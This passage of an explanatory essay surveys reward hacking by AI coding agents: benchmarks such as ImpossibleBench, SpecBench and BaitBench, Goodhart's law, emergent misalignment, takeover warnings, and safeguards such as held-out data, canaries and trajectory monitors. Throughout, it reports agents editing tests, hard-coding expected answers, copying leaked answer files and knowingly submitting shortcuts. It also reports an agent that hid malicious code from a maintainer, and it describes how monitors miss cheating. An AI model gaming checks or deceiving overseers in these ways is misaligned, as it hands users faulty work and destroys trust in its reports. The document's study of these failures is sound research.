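OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If all 82 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. When tests require something the instructions leave out, an agent that has seen the answer has an advantage over one that is only good at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

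OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review led by AI agents judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are. It found tests that were too strict, instructions that left out requirements, instructions that contradicted the tests, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The different counts also show that careful reviewers can disagree about whether an objective is sound.

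### What agents do with impossible tests

An agent whose tests contradict its instructions can follow the instructions and fail, report the problem, or find a way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass such tests. It uses a language model to alter the tests of existing tasks in two ways. A *one-off* change gives one test a wrong expected answer. For example, a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. A *conflicting* change adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so the function must return both answers for the same input.

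Each kind of change produced 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the original fix and an unchanged program failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

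GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, counted calls so that the same input gave different results, or created an object that compared as equal to anything.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt required the agent to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests. That objective is contradictory, so a pass under it is weak evidence of bad behaviour. The strictest prompt included instructions for handling a conflict. Just removing the demand to pass the tests wasn't enough, since both models still passed over 85%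 of the tasks without it.

The prompt's wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also made the problem worse, raising their pass rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. When agents could end the task by asking for a person to step in, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option also slightly lowered success on the original tasks.

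These models are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6% and Haiku 5.5 passed 3.3%, while none of them passed a conflicting task. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, which also passed more one-off tasks (21%) than conflicting ones (4%). A single wrong answer is easier to accommodate because the code needs only one special case to satisfy it. It may also do more damage in ordinary use, because the loop reports success with the wrong answer built in, whereas a loop that can't finish gets noticed.

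### What a narrower objective leaves out

Anyone can make an objective more precise by asking for less. The programmer could replace "read the dates that customers type" with "accept dates in the form 2026-03-05 and reject everything else". Everyone who read the new objective would grade a program the same way, and a few tests would cover it, but most of her customers would get an error message.

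Repairing a mismatch involves the same choice. In the task with three bugs, OpenAI's engineers could have deleted the tests for the two bugs that the instructions didn't mention. The task would then be fair, but an agent could pass without fixing two bugs the library's developers wanted fixed. The engineers could instead have added those bugs to the instructions, which would keep more of the goal but require someone to know what the developers wanted. Adding the function name `get_annotation` to the instructions for the other task would make it solvable, but would also turn an accident of the original fix into a requirement.

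The Qwen Team's filter makes the rewards more trustworthy by rejecting tasks with unclear instructions. But many real requests are unclear, and some goals develop only during the work. A model trained only on tasks that pass the filter may get little practice at noticing ambiguity and asking what the person meant.

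## When the score rises and the goal is not served

Even with a precise and consistent objective, a loop can raise the score without serving the goal. Suppose the programmer now has ten tests for her date parser, and a loop has written four candidates. R is the share of her tests that a candidate passes, and U is the share of her customers' dates that it reads correctly.

| Candidate | R | U |
|---|---|---|
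| Reads the numeric form only | 30% | 40% |
| Also reads full month names | 60% | 70% |
| Also reads short month names and handles leap years | 90% | 95% |
| Stores the answers to the ten test strings | 100% | 5% |

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate keeps the one with stored answers, which is nearly useless to customers. Among the three candidates that parse dates, a higher R comes with a higher U, so anyone who had seen only those three would have good reason to trust the tests.

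### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising the idea. The idea is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

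- *Regressional.* The score is the goal plus some error, so choosing a high score also chooses a favourable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal.* Optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking the damage. Tests may likewise track quality in ordinary programs but not in a program built around the tests.
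- *Causal.* Somebody changes the score without changing what it measures. A teacher who alters students' marks hasn't taught them anything, and an agent that edits its own tests hasn't improved the program.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody with other aims responds to the measure. In a well-known story, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A loop that trains a model on a score can create the same problem, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward.

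The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose R = U + e, where the error e is independent of U and both follow normal distributions with variances σ_U² and σ_e². If R and U are measured from their averages, then

expected U = R × σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_e²)

When true performance and the scoring error e have equal variances, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better. Repeated runs reduce only the random part of e. In this model, true performance on the goal still rises with the score, but more slowly.

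Progress toward the goal can stop while the score keeps rising if some scoring errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often extreme gaps between score and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). The paper distinguishes a *weak* law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. The top-scoring candidates are still good if extreme gaps are rare enough, but if they are more common, a large search will eventually find a candidate with one, and the top score will mostly reflect the error. In the table, the stored answers have an error of 95 points, while no other candidate's score is off by more than 10.

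### When a proxy can be hacked at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could ever make things worse. They call a way of behaving a *policy*, π, and measure its average reward J(π). A proxy R is *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way from the goal U:

J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′)

By this definition, the ten date tests are hackable, because they rank the stored answers above the parser that handles leap years. If the loop could produce only the three real parsers, the same tests would be unhackable. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do.

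Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any increase in its score means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which makes up for the loss of a clean kitchen.

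That holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also act at random, a worse policy can score higher on the proxy than a better one. For example, cleaning only the attic, and only half of the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but earns 0 on the proxy.

Under the general theorem, when an agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This limit still applies when we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score. But with a finite list of policies, a useful and unhackable proxy that differs from the goal always exists. Language models sample their output from probabilities, so they are closer to the first case.

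A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to make hacking possible under the theorem. An agent may never come across that pair, so the theorem doesn't show that hacking will happen. It also holds for a simplified setting, with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

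*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the goal under some reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before optimisation. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it serves the goal worse than the reference policy did. This is closer to what the owner of a loop wants to know, because a loop that ends with the second-best candidate is still useful, whereas the date loop would have ended with a worse parser than it started with.

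### SpecBench

In May 2026, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², published *SpecBench*, which measures how far test results overstate the quality of large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature, while the held-out tests combine the features.

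For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows and a third might filter the groups. A held-out test does all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations, and a reference program passes every test in both sets. For a candidate c, the measure is

Δ(c) = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding tools (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they used with several models) inside three outer loops. The loops were AIDE's tree search, autoresearch's rule of keeping the best candidate, and repeated revision of the latest version. Across around 2,000 runs, nearly all agents came close to passing every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores under all three loops.

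Large gaps were more common in larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The abstract gives 28 points and omits that the figure describes the worst runs instead of typical ones. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

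Some of the trend may come from thinner test coverage rather than from size itself. The small and large tasks have almost the same number of visible tests on average (53 and 54), but the large programs are about nine times as long. Small programs therefore have roughly one visible test per 100 lines, compared with one per 840 for large programs.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the agent could have built the right thing but had no signal to do so.

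Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. No outer loop was best for every tool. Codex had its best held-out score with tree search and its largest gap with the autoresearch rule, while OpenCode had its largest gap with tree search.

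In one run on the C compiler task, AIDE produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line program that stored the results of the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, but AIDE selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

The paper's appendix reprints an earlier experiment by the same team, in which agents optimised 43 small graphics-chip programs for 100 steps. The team measured the share of tasks on which the program ran faster in isolation and the share on which it sped up the training of a real model. The gap between these shares grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100. This is more direct evidence that longer search makes the problem worse, but the gap, like the similar count that AIDE² reduced,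 also includes real speedups. If an operation takes 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and argue that a positive value reflects gaming, since a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But ordinary bugs can also make a program miss the specification and produce a positive Δ. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of cases, each visible test needs one feature, and each held-out test needs five to work at once. If the failures are independent, the program passes 95% of the visible tests and 77% of the held-out ones, a gap of 18 points.

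The researchers' inspection supports this reading. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked alone but not together. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. They acknowledge that the agent was not deliberately hacking here. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, most of the gap consists of false passes.

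The C compiler that Carlini's agents built passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for AIDE runs on the same task. The compiler's developers had never used SpecBench, so they can't have gamed the visible tests. Nearly all of its roughly 50 failures came from 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs, so nothing in the loop tested for error messages. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined features. Lattner predicted that it would do poorly on code unlike its tests, and these results fit his prediction only for invalid programs.

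Honest failures and gaming both leave the customer with a faulty program, but they need different remedies. A more capable model should reduce honest failures, which would explain why stronger models had smaller gaps, but it may do nothing about gaming. The held-out score is a better guide than the gap to whether the program works, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

### BaitBench

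*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) contains tasks that separate the two explanations somewhat better. In each task, an agent is asked to predict a value from a table of data and to get the best score on a public test set. A shortcut raises the public score but gives no advantage on held-out data. In two of the three kinds of task, the agent can ignore the shortcut and still make useful predictions.

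In one kind, each record belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where βᵀx depends on the record's features x and b is a fixed offset for that entity. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate b from an entity's past values. The held-out records come from new entities, for which this is impossible. Another kind of task contains near-copies of the public test records in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can't expect to beat 50% and should report that there is nothing to learn.

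Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, with ten repeats of each combination of three task kinds, three dataset sizes and two prompts. One prompt only asked for a good score, while the other also warned against leakage, duplicates, overlapping entities and other shortcuts. Two judge models then read the records of each run and decided whether the submitted solution was a hack.

| Agent | Hacked without the warning | Hacked with the warning |
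|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall shortcut rate was 57.1%. The warning helped GPT-5.4 a lot and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little, and the other agents showed no clear improvement. Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of the tasks with overlapping entities and 72.5% of those with near-copies, but in only 16.3% of those with random labels.

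The reward hacking label is questionable here too, because the judges were told to apply it even to ordinary optimisation if the resulting solution did well on public data and badly on held-out data. Averaging a customer's past values is a sensible way to predict the next one, and an agent that had no warning couldn't know that the held-out customers would all be new. The 54.0% figure is therefore better evidence than the 60.2%, because it comes from agents that were told to avoid such shortcuts.

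Another judge model read the runs that both judges had labelled hacks and, for six of the seven agents, found signs in at least 88% of them that the agent recognised the shortcut. An agent could count as aware just for describing the shortcut as a good strategy, as DeepSeek did in 77.9% of its hacks. DeepSeek openly questioned whether the method was valid in only 1.1%. The clearest cases of gaming in the study are the 34.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's hacks in which it openly questioned the method's validity and submitted the solution anyway.

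### Two agents in the same loop

Both benchmarks contain deliberate traps, but Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, left one by accident. They develop an app that helps people memorise the Quran, and they wanted a program that takes the transcript of a recording, identifies the verses recited and splits the text by verse. The transcripts come from speech recognition and contain many errors. The program must also reject recordings that aren't recitations.

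In July 2026 they reported running an autoresearch loop on this task with two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent did three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better. A program that rejects every recording scores 2.0.

Codex's programs finished ahead, averaging 0.007 to Claude's 0.078. All six programs used much the same method, and Codex's lead was only modest after 13 experiments. Claude stopped at about that point, having refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex continued for up to 30 experiments, and much of its final lead came from memorising answers. Its programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none.

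The instructions didn't forbid this. The loop scored each program on the same recordings the agent was working on, and its failure reports included the correct answers. The objective was incomplete, and the two agents interpreted it differently: one favored general solutions without being told to, while the other pursued the literal score.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 107 of the 258 recordings held out. They also removed the answers from the failure reports and told both agents about the held-out recordings. They isolated the runs from each other because one early run had read another agent's unfinished solution, and some runs had saved notes for future ones. No program in the second study contained memorised answers.

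On held-out recordings, Codex's solutions had an average error of 0.085 in finding and splitting verses, against 0.121 for Claude's, although Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's to transfer badly. Codex did worse on the full score, at 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so that single mistake carried a penalty of 0.5. Codex's extra effort on the training score seems to have been mostly wasted but did no harm, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak law.

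With three runs per agent on one task, the study can't show how either product generally behaves. It also changed four things at once, so nobody can tell which change stopped the memorising. It does show that the same agent can memorise answers in every run of one set-up and in none of another. The best program now runs in the app in place of one that people had developed over months. Its held-out error was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old program, whose developers had never tuned it for this score.

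### Wider effects of training on hackable tasks

A hack spoils only one piece of work when the loop just revises or selects work, but if the loop trains the model, the model learns to repeat the hack. Researchers have asked whether the model then behaves worse in other ways too. They use the term *emergent misalignment* for harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations.

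In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on coding tasks from the company's own training programme that were open to reward hacking. Models that learned to hack these tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check this directly, since the tasks and models were private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and programming-contest tasks that had three known weaknesses. They told the models about the weaknesses either in a prompt, which also asked the models not to use them, or through earlier training on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts.

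With the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most runs, despite being asked not to. With the documents, the two Olmo models did, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the most misaligned runs, the average rate across the misalignment tests was 4% to 6.4% with the prompt, and 5.7% to 12.8% for the Olmo models with the documents. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run.

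Some of this may not come from hacking. In two models, the invented documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. One Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in a comparison run where hacking was impossible. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar tasks, but did not become more broadly misaligned. Training on hackable tasks can therefore spread bad behaviour, but not reliably, and nobody yet knows what determines whether it does.

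One proposed remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that the user wants the hack. The model can then learn the hack as a response to that instruction, and should be less likely to repeat it without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training a small Qwen model on coding examples that all passed their tests by hard-coding the answers. With two of the four prompts, the trained model did better than the original, probably because it had still learned to write valid code and follow instructions.

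*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) found that misalignment rose as models learned to hack, and that inoculation prompts kept it close to the level of models that had never learned to hack. Training on invented documents with the same message, that hacking is compatible with good behaviour, did not protect the models in this way, even though they came to express the belief. Inoculation aims only to stop the habit from spreading, so it leaves the hacking of the training tasks in place.

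### How far the danger extends

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings, drew a much larger conclusion at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week after the lectures, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks for himself.

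In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that training rewards a model for a high score and not for helping, and that models are learning to game the scoring. He points to a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete its task, then hid what it had done and deceived the software's maintainer. He expects that fixing reward hacks and building better evaluators will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

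The experiments above are good evidence for the first step of this argument, that agents game scores, sometimes knowingly. Their evidence on whether this behaviour spreads is mixed. They can't test whether far more capable systems would seize control, so Christiano's probabilities rest on his judgement about where the trend leads.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was more positive about existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned", though he was very worried about future ones. He wrote this in November 2025, before the incidents that Christiano describes. Evidence since then is mixed. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it offered some evidence that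 better training was the reason. But its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

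## Safeguards that keep the score meaningful

In the last section, the date loop chose a program with stored answers. Testing on a set of held-out dates would have eliminated that program. But held-out data, including the private grades in AIDE², becomes less reliable each time a loop uses it.

### Why held-out data wears out

A held-out score is trustworthy the first time it is used, because the held-out dates have not influenced the candidates. After that, each decision to keep or reject a candidate based on its score leaks a little information about those dates into later candidates, even if the agent never sees the dates.

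If somebody fixes all k candidates before scoring any of them, the risk is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pass rate measured on n examples is within

√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of the true rate. With 4,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 2.1 percentage points for one candidate and only 3.6 for a thousand.

The formula no longer applies when candidates depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the public rankings of machine learning competitions. Suppose the correct answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions are coin flips, so nobody can really beat 50%. The attacker submits 1,000 random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of the kept lists is about 50.6% correct, but their majority vote is about 61% correct. On new questions it would still score 50%. When Blum and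 Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 scored labels, the public score improved steadily while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed at chance.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports less:

1. Score the new candidate on the held-out data.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, report the new score, rounded.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

The attacker can then no longer tell which random lists did slightly better than half. The error can grow like √(k/n) with ordinary scores, but at most like (log k / n)^(1/3) with the Ladder, so even a huge number of submissions causes limited error.

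*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related method that compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on held-out data. If the two scores are close, the method reports only that they are close. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Only this second kind of report makes the held-out data much less useful for later evaluations.

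#### How fast it wears out in practice

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter Ladder on research agents. After each experiment, the agent learned only whether its model had beaten the best so far. The first try always counts as an improvement, so an agent with 50 tries and at most seven improvements can reach the seventh through C(49, 6), or about 14 million, different sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one model, so the earlier formula applies with 14 million in place of k. With 5,000 examples, the margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

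On all eight datasets, agents with yes-or-no feedback did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw full scores. On the five datasets to which the guarantee applied, the validation and fresh scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points. The agents that saw full scores didn't overfit noticeably either. Ordinary research agents apparently overfit to held-out data much more slowly than a deliberate attacker would.

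The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. The researchers detected this by giving a new agent the training data and a description of the method, limited to 128 tokens. The new agent failed to match the score at all 38 of those checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

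*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) also found that a score lost little reliability when a search used it repeatedly. Its agent enters machine learning competitions and trains on 80% of the labelled data. A hidden 10% is used to guide the search, and another hidden 10% to pick the final program. Compared with letting agents choose their own splits and report their own scores, this raised the average ranking by 13 percentile points after 24 hours and 18 after 72, according to the paper's text (its main table implies 15 and 20). Picking the final program by its search score worked almost as well as using the second hidden set, so the gain came mostly from fixed, external scoring. Much of what earlier researchers had called overfitting was probably noise from lucky splits and buggy scoring code.

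These results come from datasets with thousands of examples, while a harness search may have only 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, the yes-or-no Ladder guarantees accuracy only to within ±17 points at the first improvement and ±33 at the seventh. These are worst-case bounds, but they are too loose to rely on, so a loop that small needs fresh tasks for its final measurement. Running many agents in parallel weakens the guarantee further if each gets its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Sixteen agents should therefore share one record of the best score.

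### Separate roles and mechanical checks

Held-out data doesn't help when the scoring program is broken. Wahi reports a case from an early prototype in which a judge model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder.

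Rating everything 3 can easily be more accurate than using a poor judge. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4, the constant rating is off by 0.67 on average, while a judge that gives 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33. The constant rating would probably have been more accurate on held-out code too.

#### Four classes of failure

Wahi sorts eleven failures from his loops into four classes:

- *Judge bias.* One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as defensive.
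- *Harness and metric failures.* The deleted rubric belongs here. In the opposite case, an agent gave correct answers in a list, which crashed the scoring script and could reduce its score to zero.
- *Ground-truth errors.* These include the wrong tax label, and a case whose reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation.
- *Reward hacking.* Agents found files from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on one suite, compared with 68% when they had no access to files. In another case, the optimiser made an agent fill its explanations with the judge's favourite terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

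#### What may overrule what

Wahi's current system divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it:

1. A *critic* reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause.
2. An *optimiser* drafts a small edit to the agent's prompt.
3. A coordinating agent runs mechanical checks. The edit may normally change at most two instructions and add one example. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still parse and ask for the same output format.
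4. A judge model called the *Teacher* reads the edit and decides, among other things, whether it states a general rule or memorises a case.
5. The coordinating agent applies the edit and reruns the training cases. It undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

The critic, optimiser and Teacher have no tools, so they can't look for answer files. The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection, but it can reject an edit that passes the mechanical checks. The mechanical checks take precedence because an optimiser can learn to write text that persuades a judge model, but such text has no effect on a program that counts edits. The checks also add almost no compute. In one run, the critic, optimiser and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation used about 45 million.

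In roughly 50 rounds, the safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases therefore caught more bad edits than any single mechanical check, but it works only if the evaluator is sound. The count also somewhat overstates the system's performance because it includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop promoted it and a person caught it.

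#### Cases that no honest agent can pass

No sensible reading of the contract would produce the reference answer in the faulty full-stop case, so an agent that passed it had almost certainly seen the answer. Wahi now plants such *canary* cases, and a perfect score triggers an audit.

A canary can reveal leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked. But an agent that raises its score by using wording the judge scores highly would still fail the canary, so the canary wouldn't detect the gaming. An agent that recognised the canary could also fail it on purpose. In a training loop, the canary must not count towards the reward, or training would reinforce the cheating.

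ImpossibleBench applies the same idea to hundreds of tasks, so researchers can measure how well a safeguard works. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. Read-only access preserved performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases for particular inputs.

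Wahi's evidence is much weaker than this. It is one author's account of ten suites with 9 to 100 cases each, using single runs and one family of models, with no comparison to a loop that lacks the safeguards. His best evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases comes from one suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often moved the result by one case. The report is a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often these failures happen or how much each safeguard helps.

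### Monitoring how the agent reached the result

A test suite checks the finished program, so it can't distinguish an agent that fixed a bug from one that downloaded the published fix. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team examined how its coding model passed the training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it, but the model still fetched a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on test results would tend to reinforce this behavior. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time.

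The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including the commands, network requests and files opened. It checks the record against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page of the original fix. If the monitor finds a match, the training program lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

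The team then tested models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the averages, with the total added:

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor flagged a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no flag ("clean") | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

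The same monitor was used to train the model and to decide which passes were clean. A model that learns to avoid the listed patterns may still use shortcuts that aren't on the list, and these would count as clean passes. If a quarter of the monitored model's clean passes were undetected shortcuts, and none of the other model's were, the gain would shrink from 20 points to 5. The comparison may also be unfair to the unmonitored model, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, even on tasks the model could have solved without a shortcut.

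Monitors can miss much of the cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions, Zhong and colleagues found that judge models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. The Qwen Team's monitor works differently, so these rates may not apply to it, but its tasks are also of the more complex kind.

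An independent check would run both finished models on new tasks where the known shortcuts are impossible. The fixes would not exist online, the agents would have no internet access or later project history, and the evaluator would restore the original tests before scoring. Ordinary pass rates would then be enough to tell which model is better at fixing bugs, without any monitor. People who didn't know which model had made each attempt could also read a random sample of the passes, in case some shortcut remained. Such a check is practical, since the team blocked internet access when testing models in another experiment in the same paper. If the monitored model kept a large lead, the monitor would have made it better at the task, but if the lead disappeared, training would mostly have taught it to avoid the listed patterns.

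### Revising the evaluator as the agent improves

The Qwen Team kept changing its monitor because the model kept finding new shortcuts. Other evaluators also become less useful once nearly every candidate passes, because their scores can't distinguish good candidates from better ones.

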